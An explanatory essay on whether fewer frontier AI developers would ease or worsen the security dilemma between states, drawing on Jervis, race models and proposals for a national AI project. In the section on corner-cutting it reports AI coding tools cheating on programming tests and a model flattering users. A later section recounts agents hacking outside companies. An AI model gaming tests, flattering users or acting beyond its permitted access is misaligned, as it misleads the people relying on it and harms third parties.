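# Whether fewer AI developers ease or worsen the security dilemma between states

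## What the security dilemma is and what "fewer developers" can mean

In international relations, the security dilemma is the situation in which many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond by arming, finding allies or striking early, and the first state can end up in more danger than before, even though none of them wanted a fight. Scholars have used the idea mostly to explain arms races and wars among states with armies, navies and nuclear missiles.

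Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, raises the same problem. Only a few organisations can train such systems, and governments do not want their economies and armed forces to depend on somebody else's (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Some people who worry about a race between states would like fewer organisations to develop these systems.

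Whether that would help is open to dispute. Merging developers removes domestic competitors, and a laboratory with no domestic rival has less reason to skimp on safety to finish first. But the same merger can look like a bid for dominance to other governments, which see a country's chips, researchers and money gathered in one place and have to guess what its government wants them for. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs both effects for the United States and its allies. Pooled computing power might give the United States a long enough lead to slow down later, but it might also prompt China to pool its own. The paper reaches no conclusion on whether racing between the two countries would rise or fall on balance.

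### How the dilemma works

Herz (1950) coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, when the United States and the Soviet Union had both recently acquired the atom bomb, but he thought the problem was far older. He argued that wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack and so gathers power. This makes the others more insecure and compels them to prepare for the worst.

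Herz described a vicious circle, and the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when it escalates quickly and when it hardly operates at all. Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, supplies the definition that most later work uses. Its plainest illustration compares states with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which alarms only burglars. States seldom have such purely defensive measures available. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies, so it threatened others whatever the British intended.

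To show how states that want peace can still fail to get it, Jervis uses two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, several hunters surround a stag. If all of them stay at their posts, they eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Staying is cooperation (C), which between states means disarming or holding back; running off is defection (D), which means arming. With a player's own move written first, the order of preference is:

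- Stag Hunt: CC, then DC, then DD, then CD
- Prisoner's Dilemma: DC, then CC, then DD, then CD

The two games differ only in how players rank the top two outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, so defection is the only rational choice in a single round, though cooperation can become rational if the game repeats without a fixed end. In the Stag Hunt, every player most prefers mutual cooperation, but it can still collapse because each hunter has to trust the others not to panic, misunderstand or give in to temptation.

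Officials sometimes reason this way. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built alone, it would gain; if Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, both would spend a lot of money and be in the same position as before. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

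Of the four outcomes, the last one does most of the damage. The fear of being exploited (CD), Jervis argues, drives the dilemma most strongly. He ranks the outcomes without attaching numbers to them, but a small calculation shows why he singles this one out. Let p be the chance that the other side cooperates. Cooperation is then the better bet in a Stag Hunt when

p > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

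Give the four outcomes, from best to worst, the invented values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a player should cooperate if the other is more likely than not to do so. Now change only the worst value, from 1 to −6. The threshold jumps from one half to eight ninths. Nobody has become more aggressive, and everyone still prefers the stag, but each now needs to be almost certain of the others before staying put. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma no value of p is high enough, since CC is worth less than DC.)

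For AI, the CD outcome means that one state slows down while its rival does not. People disagree widely about how bad that would be. Those who expect a short lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, are in effect assigning this outcome a payoff far below −6. Those who expect the laggard to catch up within a year are assigning it a mild loss. American officials and scientists had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

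A state that could withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding, so it need not act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on every side. Jervis uses this contrast to explain why Austria claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics and Britain rejected the idea.

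Fewer developers could therefore affect the security dilemma even if no government's aims changed. A merged programme might raise what its owner stands to gain from racing ahead, or what a rival stands to lose by holding back. It might also make a promise of restraint easier to believe, because one organisation is easier to bind than five. These effects can offset each other.

Governments can also misread each other. Jervis describes a common mistake in which a government that believes its peaceful purpose is obvious treats the other side's alarm as evidence of bad intent, and arms further. His example is from 1949, when a senator asked Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, about the treaty that founded NATO. Acheson answered that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Officials who set up a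 national AI programme for defensive reasons could make the same mistake. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when, anxious not to provoke a needless conflict, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that two conditions largely determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. He divides it into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

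Distinguishability is whether others can tell a state's defensive capabilities from its offensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns is easy to identify as defensive because it cannot move. Most capabilities are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its advancing troops. Jervis thinks this second condition, when it holds, is more powerful than the first, because an advantage for the defence only softens the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly abolishes it.

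Together the two conditions produce four situations.

| Which side has the advantage | Can others tell offence from defence? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first in a crisis | Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it |
| Defence | No | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can find compatible policies | Most periods of history |
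| Offence | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible; others get warning of it | Hypothetical only: both sides rely on missile submarines, and both can hunt them down |
| Defence | Yes | Doubly stable | Counterfactual: Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood trenches and machine guns |

The table has less historical support than a reader might assume. Jervis has no real case for the third row, and his example for the fourth is a world that would have existed if people had known that the technology of the time favoured defenders. The same decade also appears in the first row, because generals and ministers believed that the technology favoured attackers, and they planned and acted accordingly. Experience of major war gives little guidance about AI, so governments' beliefs about attack and defence may matter at least as much as the truth.

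Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offence and defence. Nobody can reliably stop a nuclear attack, but a state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, can make an attack pointless. Jervis treats this as equivalent to the defence having the advantage. By the same reasoning, defending one's cities against missiles counts as offensive, since it would let a state strike without fear of retaliation. He mentions this reasoning as one rationale for the agreements that limited anti-missile defences. So a system's effect on the other side matters more than what it is called, and calling an AI programme "defensive" will not reassure a rival who expects it to undo his deterrent.

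Later scholars built formal models of the offence-defence balance and tested it, and some of the tests have not supported Jervis. Rosato (2026) makes a more basic challenge in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If he is right, rearranging the developers inside the United States or China could change what the two countries compete over, and perhaps how dangerously, but would be very unlikely to stop them competing. On Jervis's older view, the strength of the dilemma varies, so rearranging developers could make more difference.

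### Fearful states and greedy ones

The discussion so far has assumed that states mainly want to be safe, but some also want to expand for reasons other than security. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls these states "greedy". He prefers the word to "aggressive" or "expansionist", which don't distinguish a state that takes territory out of fear from one that simply wants it. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and showing resolve. If the state is insecure instead, the same build-up may feed the fear that caused the trouble.

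The dilemma is clearest between two security-seekers, because their conflict needs no other explanation. It isn't limited to that case, though Randall Schweller, another international-relations scholar, has argued that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state is present. Glaser disagrees, because a greedy state may also be frightened. His earlier article, *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), calls such insecure greedy states the most important type that Jervis's models overlook. Restraint towards an insecure greedy state can still be worthwhile if reducing its fear matters more than the military strength the other side gives up, but restraint gains nothing if the greedy state already feels safe.

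A state that wants only security has Stag Hunt preferences when it faces another such state. On Glaser's account, its preferences shift to those of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it faces a greedy rival, because expansion then becomes useful as protection. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is. Mere uncertainty about the rival could plausibly have some of the same effect on the state's preferences.

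Even certainty about each other's good intentions would not be quite enough to reassure two states, because a state that seeks only safety may still attack if it is frightened. As Glaser notes in a footnote, its rival would have to know that it is neither greedy nor afraid. Even then, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a peaceful government that builds a powerful AI programme will one day hand it to another government whose character nobody can know in advance.

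### Four things that "fewer developers" can mean

Here, a developer is a firm or state body that can train frontier AI itself. The players in Jervis's games are states. This difference causes much confusion, because the number of developers may change while the number of players stays the same.

The number of developers within one country can fall because two laboratories merge, one runs out of money, or one decides to help another instead of competing with it. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises the last of these. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it. The case for such steps is mostly about competition between firms, and a rival state would still face the same country, perhaps with a stronger leading firm.

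A single national programme goes further by placing all or nearly all of a country's frontier development in one project that a government directs or closely supervises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the idea famous in a 2024 essay. Kalash thinks outright seizure of the laboratories is unlikely in most democracies and points to a softer trend, in which governments gain influence through subsidies, procurement, export controls and small shareholdings. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake, and the Indian government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a firm that has had public support. Such shareholdings bring the state closer to the developers without reducing their number, but they may make it harder for other countries to tell a private laboratory from a government project.

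Reducing the number of states with frontier AI is a different proposal because it changes who the players are. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should build a clear lead and delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips. Under this plan, the excluded states would have to accept something close to the CD outcome, in which a state cooperates while its rival defects, even though they had not chosen to cooperate.

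The fourth meaning is a single joint international project, in which several states build frontier AI together and agree not to build it separately. The investor Ian Hogarth proposed a version in 2023 in which the most dangerous research would take place only in a shared, secure facility. The effect of such a project on the security dilemma would depend almost entirely on which states joined. If both the United States and China did, the two main rivals would be working together, but if only the United States and its allies did, Beijing might see the project as little different from a large American programme.

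An argument for one of these need not hold for another. The tendency of competing firms to cut corners is a reason to merge them, but it has no direct bearing on whether a second country should have frontier AI. Forethought's analysis compares one Western project with several, and the main risk it identifies, that a single project would concentrate power within the West, takes a different form when several governments share control. People who agree that "fewer would be safer" may be recommending policies with opposite effects on a rival state's fears.

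### How many developers there are in late 2026

No official register of frontier developers exists, and any count depends on the definition of "frontier". The usual list has four companies, all American. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (October 2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the contenders. This list reflects commercial rivalry more than capability, so xAI's inclusion as a frontier developer is the least certain. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models.

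China is the only other country with an obvious claim to be near the frontier. El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language round-up of November's leading models, puts the Chinese firm DeepSeek beside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But it praises DeepSeek's latest release for value for money among open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, from early December, assumes that the closed models of American firms have a large lead in capability. Neither source is a measurement, so the working figure here is four firms in one country at the frontier, with several more American and Chinese developers behind them.

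New models released in the autumn did not change that picture. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models and Google released Gemini Neon, and Mowshowitz covered both in *AI #196* in late November. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. IBTimes Australia reported that the heads of the four American firms had endorsed a slower pace of development in September, and that critics called this understanding a cartel. It would restrain the four firms without merging any of them, so it is an alternative to consolidation as a way to stop racing.

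Other firms in the industry have moved both toward and away from consolidation. Apple decided in January to base its future models on Google's, while Amazon released an open-weight model and Microsoft invested in its own models, as Shivam describes in *AI in 2026*. The year's prominent takeover, Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, still needs regulators' approval and should close in the first half of 2027. It would join a chipmaker to a platform where developers share models, and would not change the number of frontier developers.

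## How the number of competitors affects safety and speed

A developer in the lead can use some of that lead to take precautions. How much of it the developer can use this way depends on how close its rivals are and how badly they want to stop it winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), which later papers on AI races still build on. They conclude that fewer competitors usually make the race safer, with exceptions that matter a good deal for mergers.

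### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between zero and a ceiling μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. More safety therefore lowers a team's score, but a team that is 0.2 more capable than its rival can choose a safety level 0.2 higher and still tie.

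After that, only the winner's safety level, s, counts. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and everybody gets 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it minds the other's victory. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

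Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. They do this under three assumptions about information. Suppose first that nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

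s = μ / (e × n), or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Extra teams lower s because each team wins less often, so it has less to lose from its own recklessness.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between the top two. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. So the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, and anything higher invites the runner-up to overtake. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give safety of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. (The runner-up could win by dropping to 0.2, but conceding is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to bother.)

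In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take larger risks. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1, which means the largest possible gap in capability equals the full range of safety levels.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
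| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them in every column of the table. It is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to hurry than one that can't see any rivals. The model leaves out any reassurance that governments might get from watching each other, so it doesn't settle whether transparency calms states.

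More teams can also be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a disaster risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams, which they think would help only in very specific situations. They say the most useful way to influence the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

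Having fewer teams lowers the risk, but only modestly. At full enmity and full information, going from five teams to two lowers it from 83% to 67%. Most of the risk remains until only one team is left, and mergers within one country cannot remove a foreign rival.

### Which rival holds the leader back

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, though they note that the model could allow differences. Those differences are central when one rival is a domestic firm and another is a laboratory in a hostile state. The following invented example extends their full-information case to two unequal rivals.

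A leading laboratory has a home rival 0.1 behind it, with an enmity of 0.3, and a foreign rival 0.3 behind it, with an enmity of 0.9. Each rival limits the leader's safety to its gap divided by its enmity, which is about 0.33 in both cases (0.1/0.3 and 0.3/0.9). If the leader absorbs the home rival and nothing else changes, the foreign rival still limits its safety to the same level, so the chance of disaster stays at 67%.

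Other numbers give other answers, because the leader has to respect whichever limit is lower.

| Case | Home rival: gap, enmity | Foreign rival: gap, enmity | Leader's safety before merger | After merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pressure | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Home rival closer | 0.05, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Foreign rival further behind | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
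| Foreign rival very close | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.09, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Merger alarms the foreign rival | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6 (rising to 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A merger helps when the pressure to move fast comes from the domestic rival. In the last row, the merger would have raised safety to 0.5, but it alarms the foreign government, whose enmity rises by half, and the gain disappears. This is the security dilemma, which a model with fixed enmity cannot show. The example also holds the lead over the foreign rival constant, whereas a real merger might lengthen it.

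This is consistent with the finding that fewer teams are safer on average. The average treats teams as interchangeable, and with fewer random draws the top two tend to be further apart (the expected gap is μ/(n + 1)). An actual merger removes a particular team, and if that team wasn't the leader's closest rival, the gap between the top two stays the same.

A rival with three times the enmity exerts the same pressure from three times as far behind. If the four American firms at the frontier are close together and the Chinese developers are well behind them, the American firms could easily put more pressure on each other than the Chinese developers do, and a merger between American firms would then improve safety somewhat. But nobody has measured enmity, and a Chinese government that expected American superintelligence to end its independence would have a lot of it.

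### More actors, more chances for a mistake

Even without rivalry, there is a reason to want fewer developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that would affect all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. The agent who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate of the step's value, and the more agents there are, the more likely one of them has made a large error.

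Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe to release. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. Perfect goodwill among them would not lower these chances, whereas in the full-information race above, a leader whose rivals felt no enmity would take every precaution.

I would expect the real effect to be weaker than this arithmetic suggests

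Developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and probably make many of the same errors. Only some of the actors trying to build advanced AI could do serious harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but very few of those programmes could have trained a frontier system.

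Developers can also address this problem without merging. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone when others disagree. If five laboratories each agreed not to release a system over the objections of the other four, they would get much of the benefit of merging. They would also keep five separate opinions about whether the system was safe, while a merged programme might have only its director's.

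### When losing isn't fatal and rules are possible

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team wins, and they leave out regulators. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes both assumptions for competing firms. In its model, firms share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize, but firms that lose the prize keep the rest of their value, and arriving early only improves a firm's odds of winning. A firm with a one-year head start over two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

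Each firm decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Slowing down by a month lets safety research catch up, and a firm accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and derives it as

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. More firms raise the hurdle in two ways. Each firm counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each has more rivals from whom to take the prize. (π falls a little as N rises, but not by enough to reverse this.) The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two firms, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If a common rule set the pace for all of them, it would be 0.25%.

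| Scenario in Gan's model | Months to get through the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five firms racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three firms, common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Three firms, common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The "takeoff period" runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits other parts of the model to match, so these percentages aren't forecasts. When he starts from 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

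Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any single number. Going from three firms to two helps, but delaying all three by a year helps slightly more and doesn't require a merger. Restraint by one firm alone does much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan also finds that the number of firms would stop mattering if they all published their capability findings immediately, since no firm could then get ahead.

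Gan's model fits a merger imperfectly. Each firm brings its own computing power, so going from three firms to two removes one firm's chips, whereas a merged firm would keep them. He cites a closer match by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed. Gan also tries a version in which every firm adds a fixed hazard. Firms may then put less into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one firm to five. For relations between states, the model's most important omission is a foreign rival. A government would judge a rule that slowed American firms by a year differently if it expected China to use the year to catch up.

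Even with only two competitors, the result can be either restraint or a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause as long as they haven't gone too far beyond what safety research can handle, and race once they have. But racing at full speed can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

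### Two states deciding whether to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, replace teams with two states. Each either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They let the cost of losing control, C, exceed the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Enmity in the older model measures how bad defeat is compared with disaster, so a worse disaster simply means lower enmity. If W is the winner's advantage (1 when the winner takes all), the two models match when

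e = W / (1 + C).

Two governments that hate each other as much as ever can therefore still have low "enmity" in the relevant sense if both fear the technology enough.

The new model differs more in offering a plain choice between pausing and racing, which can leave more than one stable outcome. With the two states level, a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

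- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. They are in Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, as in the Stag Hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state has a lead of 0.2, enough for an 88% chance of winning if both follow the same policy, the outcome depends on C. If C is 5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard follows, so a mutual pause that had depended on trust becomes the only stable outcome. If C is 2, the leader still pauses but the laggard races to overtake it, so the mutual pause that was possible between equals no longer is. A merger that lengthened a country's lead could therefore make a mutual pause certain or impossible, depending on how much the laggard fears losing control of AI.

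Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November. However, their evidence on governments stops in 2024, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an American administration that in 2025 dismissed AI safeguards as threats to the country's technological leadership. Roussel and colleagues also model each state as a single decision-maker that plays the game only once. They expect that more states would leave less room for a moratorium, but they take this from Armstrong and colleagues rather than deriving it.

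Other models of races between states put less weight on the number of players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players, citing the contest between the United States and China, and says its main qualitative result also holds with more players. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that one-shot models cannot represent a threat to resume racing if the other side cheats. In their model, knowledge builds up over time, and the leader can share some discoveries if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. When the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large; if it is too large, the laggard has no threat to make.

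There is little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. In the Armstrong model, the runner-up gives up when the gap is wide enough. Real laggards may gamble instead, although nuclear-armed governments have little in common with volunteers in a laboratory game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game to more than two companies, but uses language models as the players. Their strategies were more extreme than those of humans, so they are a poor guide to what people would do with more competitors.

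### Do competing firms cut corners?

The models all assume that competition tempts developers to skimp on safety. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that firms already do. His most direct evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

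Brundage also notes that by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He concedes that better procedures could explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, firms would be catching more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems. On security, he cites RAND researchers who judged that the leading companies were years away from keeping out sophisticated state hackers, even though the same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

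These cases show more clearly that laboratories rushed than that competition caused them to. Nobody can observe the same laboratories without rivals, and a monopoly might also have weak security. The policy clauses are better evidence of competition's effect because they explicitly make a firm's safeguards depend on what its competitors do.

Forethought argues that competition can also improve safety. Rivals have reasons to find and expose faults in each other's systems. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than the competition, and they may build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew it, but they can't see whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model. Most of the damage from such a theft would also fall on other people. So competition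 probably improves the kinds of safety that customers notice, and does much less for the kinds that matter most in a race between states.

Merging a country's AI developers would not remove all the domestic pressure to race, since teams inside a single project can race each other, as Forethought points out. Regulation could reduce racing between firms without merging them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult outside the borders of a sovereign state. National mergers therefore address domestic racing, for which governments already have another tool.

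Whether they will use it is less clear. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Requiring firms to devote more computing power to safety would help more, but they would partly offset the benefit by doing more research. If the three firms in his model each had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%.

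The foreign race also makes domestic rules harder to justify to politicians. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law, but the same argument can be made against any rule that slows American firms, and it is strongest when the race is close.

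## Whether a merged programme widens the lead, and how a rival answers

As long as the race with China is close, politicians have a reason to reject rules that slow American firms. Some advocates of a single national programme want the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down without losing its lead. Whether a merger would produce such a lead depends on how much faster the merged programme went and how China responded.

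### The case for one programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a merged programme in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the most capable humans, to matter so much in war that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He also expects Western laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily under government leadership, so that one project has the best scientists and as many chips as it can get.

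He thinks a private company probably can't protect its models from Chinese intelligence services once they make stealing those models their top priority. Protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, secure workplaces and guarded data centres, and he thinks this requires the government. He argues that security alone is in some sense enough to make a government project necessary.

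*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of the West's lead over China will matter for safety, because two sides in a tight race would each abandon caution for fear of the other. It adds that the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, but separate laboratories would have to coordinate to do so. Suppose the best American firm is 12 months ahead of China and two months ahead of the next American firm. If it stops for six months to fix a fault, its American competitor overtakes it. A merged programme with the same lead over China could stop for six months and still be six months ahead.

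A binding rule on all American firms could produce the same pause, but Aschenbrenner fears that regulators couldn't keep up in a year when the situation changed every week and officials had to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He isn't confident that a government project would cope either. He also doesn't insist on literal nationalisation. The project might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies.

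The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves orders to the front of the queue.

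The Commission does not ask the companies to merge in that wording. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), reported for Reuters that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Four competing contractors would satisfy the recommendation, and they would keep racing each other with more money.

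Neither proposal has produced a merged programme. Aschenbrenner predicted that one would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast could still come true. He also expected a frightening event, such as AI systems hacking critical systems on their own, to help change minds in Washington. Something like this has since happened. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts that in July more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies and over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for a slower pace. The government responded with the voluntary White House accord, which left the firms separate. Several developers have pledged $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for science, but this pools a little of their capacity and none of their frontier research.

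The idea still has supporters, some of whom care little about beating China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that oligarchs shouldn't control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. The Commission, meanwhile, has recently focused much of its attention on data and chips. Kuiken, now its vice chair, said in August that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has chapters on China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. The Commission marked ten of the report's 30 recommendations as most important, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese service (2026).

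Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about AI but objects that they would also have implied Manhattan Projects for other technologies that never had one. Economics might not force a merger either. Hadshar and Davidson, in an analysis for Forethought, point out that a market can support two projects if revenue is more than double the cost of training. If AGI cost $100 billion to train and earned $250 billion, two developers could each pay to train it, split the revenue and come out $25 billion ahead.

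### What happens to the lead if China merges too

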